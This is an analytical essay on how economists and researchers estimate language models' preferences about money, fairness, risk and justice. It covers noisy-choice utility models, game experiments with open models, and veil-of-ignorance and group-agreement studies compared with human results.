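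X is the model's payoff, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental result. The θ (theta) weights measure concern for money, for the partner's share of it, for equality and for the environment. For a single choice among n actions, the chance of picking action a is

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{U(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{U(a')/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

Here ε is the chance that the model picks at random, and τ is the noise in its other choices. In longer games, the method also accounts for short-sighted planning, discounting of later results and a tendency to repeat the last action.

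Suppose a model picks 50 each over a split of 100 and 20 in 90% of cases. It might strongly prefer the equal split but pick at random one time in five, which would lead it to choose the unequal split 10% of the time. It might instead have only a mild preference and never pick at random. Raising the stakes distinguishes the two, because random slips stay at 10%, while a model with a mild preference will choose the equal split almost every time once the difference in value is large enough. The same problem arises with people, as Heufer and colleagues showed when they corrected for mistakes. For models, the cause may also be a fixed habit, such as favouring the first label, which repeating the question in the same form won't reveal.

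Abels and colleagues applied their method to three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In standard questionnaires, all three weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in games where helping the partner could cost them money, that weight was close to zero. The weight on equality was near zero in both settings unless the instructions told the model to care about inequality, and then the estimates closely matched the instructions. A developer relying on the questionnaires would therefore have expected much more generosity than the models showed in the games.

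The method cannot represent risk aversion (ρ), because U is linear in money. In one game, players could lose money and harm the environment unless they contributed enough together. A risk-averse model would contribute to avoid the loss, but under this formula its contribution has to be attributed to some other motive. All three models appeared to put more weight on the environment in this game than in one about sharing a natural resource, and risk aversion could account for part of that difference.

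Fitted numbers can also be inconsistent with the choices they summarise. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a game where one player offers a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. It reports an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54 for Google's Gemma, and that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player with that α would reject anything below about 24% of the total.

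### A matched test

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) comes closest to measuring attitudes to both risk and inequality with matched amounts. It estimated GPT's preferences from how it divided budgets between two risky payments and, in a separate task, between itself and another person. But GPT knew which share was its own, so the study did not compare a private gamble with a choice behind a veil of ignorance that had the same prospects.

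For a model, researchers could remove the chooser's stake altogether. The model would decide for users, who could each receive a certain amount or face some combination of 100 and 20. Lowering the certain amount until the model switched would show which rule it followed:

| Rule the model follows | One user, coin toss | Two users, same luck | Two users, opposite luck | Two users, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
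| Highest average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Caution about each user's risk (ρ = 1), no concern for equality | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 60 |
| Equality between users (k = −1), no caution | 60 | 60 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Harsanyi's sum, with logarithmic utilities | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

In the last column, one named user gets 100 and the other gets 20. A model with a preference for equal chances would accept this less readily than a coin toss to decide who gets the 100.

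The researchers would need to repeat each question, change its wording and swap the order of the options. They should also ask the model to state what each user would receive, to distinguish arithmetic errors from preferences. People could answer the same questions for comparison. Cooper and colleagues have already asked people about personal risk and inequality using matched descriptions of lives, and the researchers could give a model that survey almost unchanged.

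### Can a model choose from behind a veil?

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that a language model might come closer to Rawls's ideal than any person can, because it has no place in the society it chooses for. A wealthy person behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. A model has no class, gender or nationality of its own, but its training text contains arguments from people in many different positions. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere".

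Neuman also explains why a model might only seem impartial. It may be applying a principle of justice, but it could give the same answer by averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or using language that later training rewarded. To tell these explanations apart, Neuman proposes using invented social groups, reversing which group is badly off, and comparing models before and after training on human preferences. The draft reports no results from these tests.

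*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* offers some evidence from groups of five AI agents that tried to agree, behind a veil of ignorance, on one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's four principles of justice. The table leaves out two principles that few groups chose.

| Groups | Highest minimum income | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 1 | 23 | 7 |
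| 33 AI groups, main comparison | 0 | 29 | 3 |
| 33 AI groups, US models | 4 | 21 | 6 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, English | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, Spanish | 0 | 17 | 15 |

The AI groups favoured the same principle as people did, but the original experiment is famous, so its result was probably in the training text. The answers also changed with the models' country of origin and the language of the agents' descriptions. People's views of justice vary between cultures too, but the variation in the models' answers makes it hard to treat any one model's answer as universal.

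Having no stake doesn't guarantee impartiality. When Hosseini and Khanna assigned models the role of one of the recipients, the models' answers changed, sometimes in favour of that role and sometimes against it. People's answers did not change significantly. A human spectator paid a fixed fee also has nothing to gain, so a lack of self-interest alone is no reason to prefer a model's judgment.

A defender could reply that people also learn about justice from what they hear and read, and that a good argument is no worse because a model produced it. This is a good reason to examine a model's arguments but a weaker reason to count its choices as evidence, since 29 of 33 groups could agree simply because they learned from the same text. Neuman likewise wants models to advise people, but says a model's recommendation cannot by itself make a distribution legitimate.

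A model's choices behind a veil of ignorance could still reveal something about risk aversion and fairness concern. Suppose a model divides 120 units between two strangers, then divides them again while imagining that it has an even chance of being either one. It has no payoff of its own to protect in either case, so a consistent impartial rule should give the same answer both times. If the model chooses a more equal split behind the veil, it may be imitating human caution or repeating what it has read about Rawls. Describing the same choice without familiar veil language would help show which.
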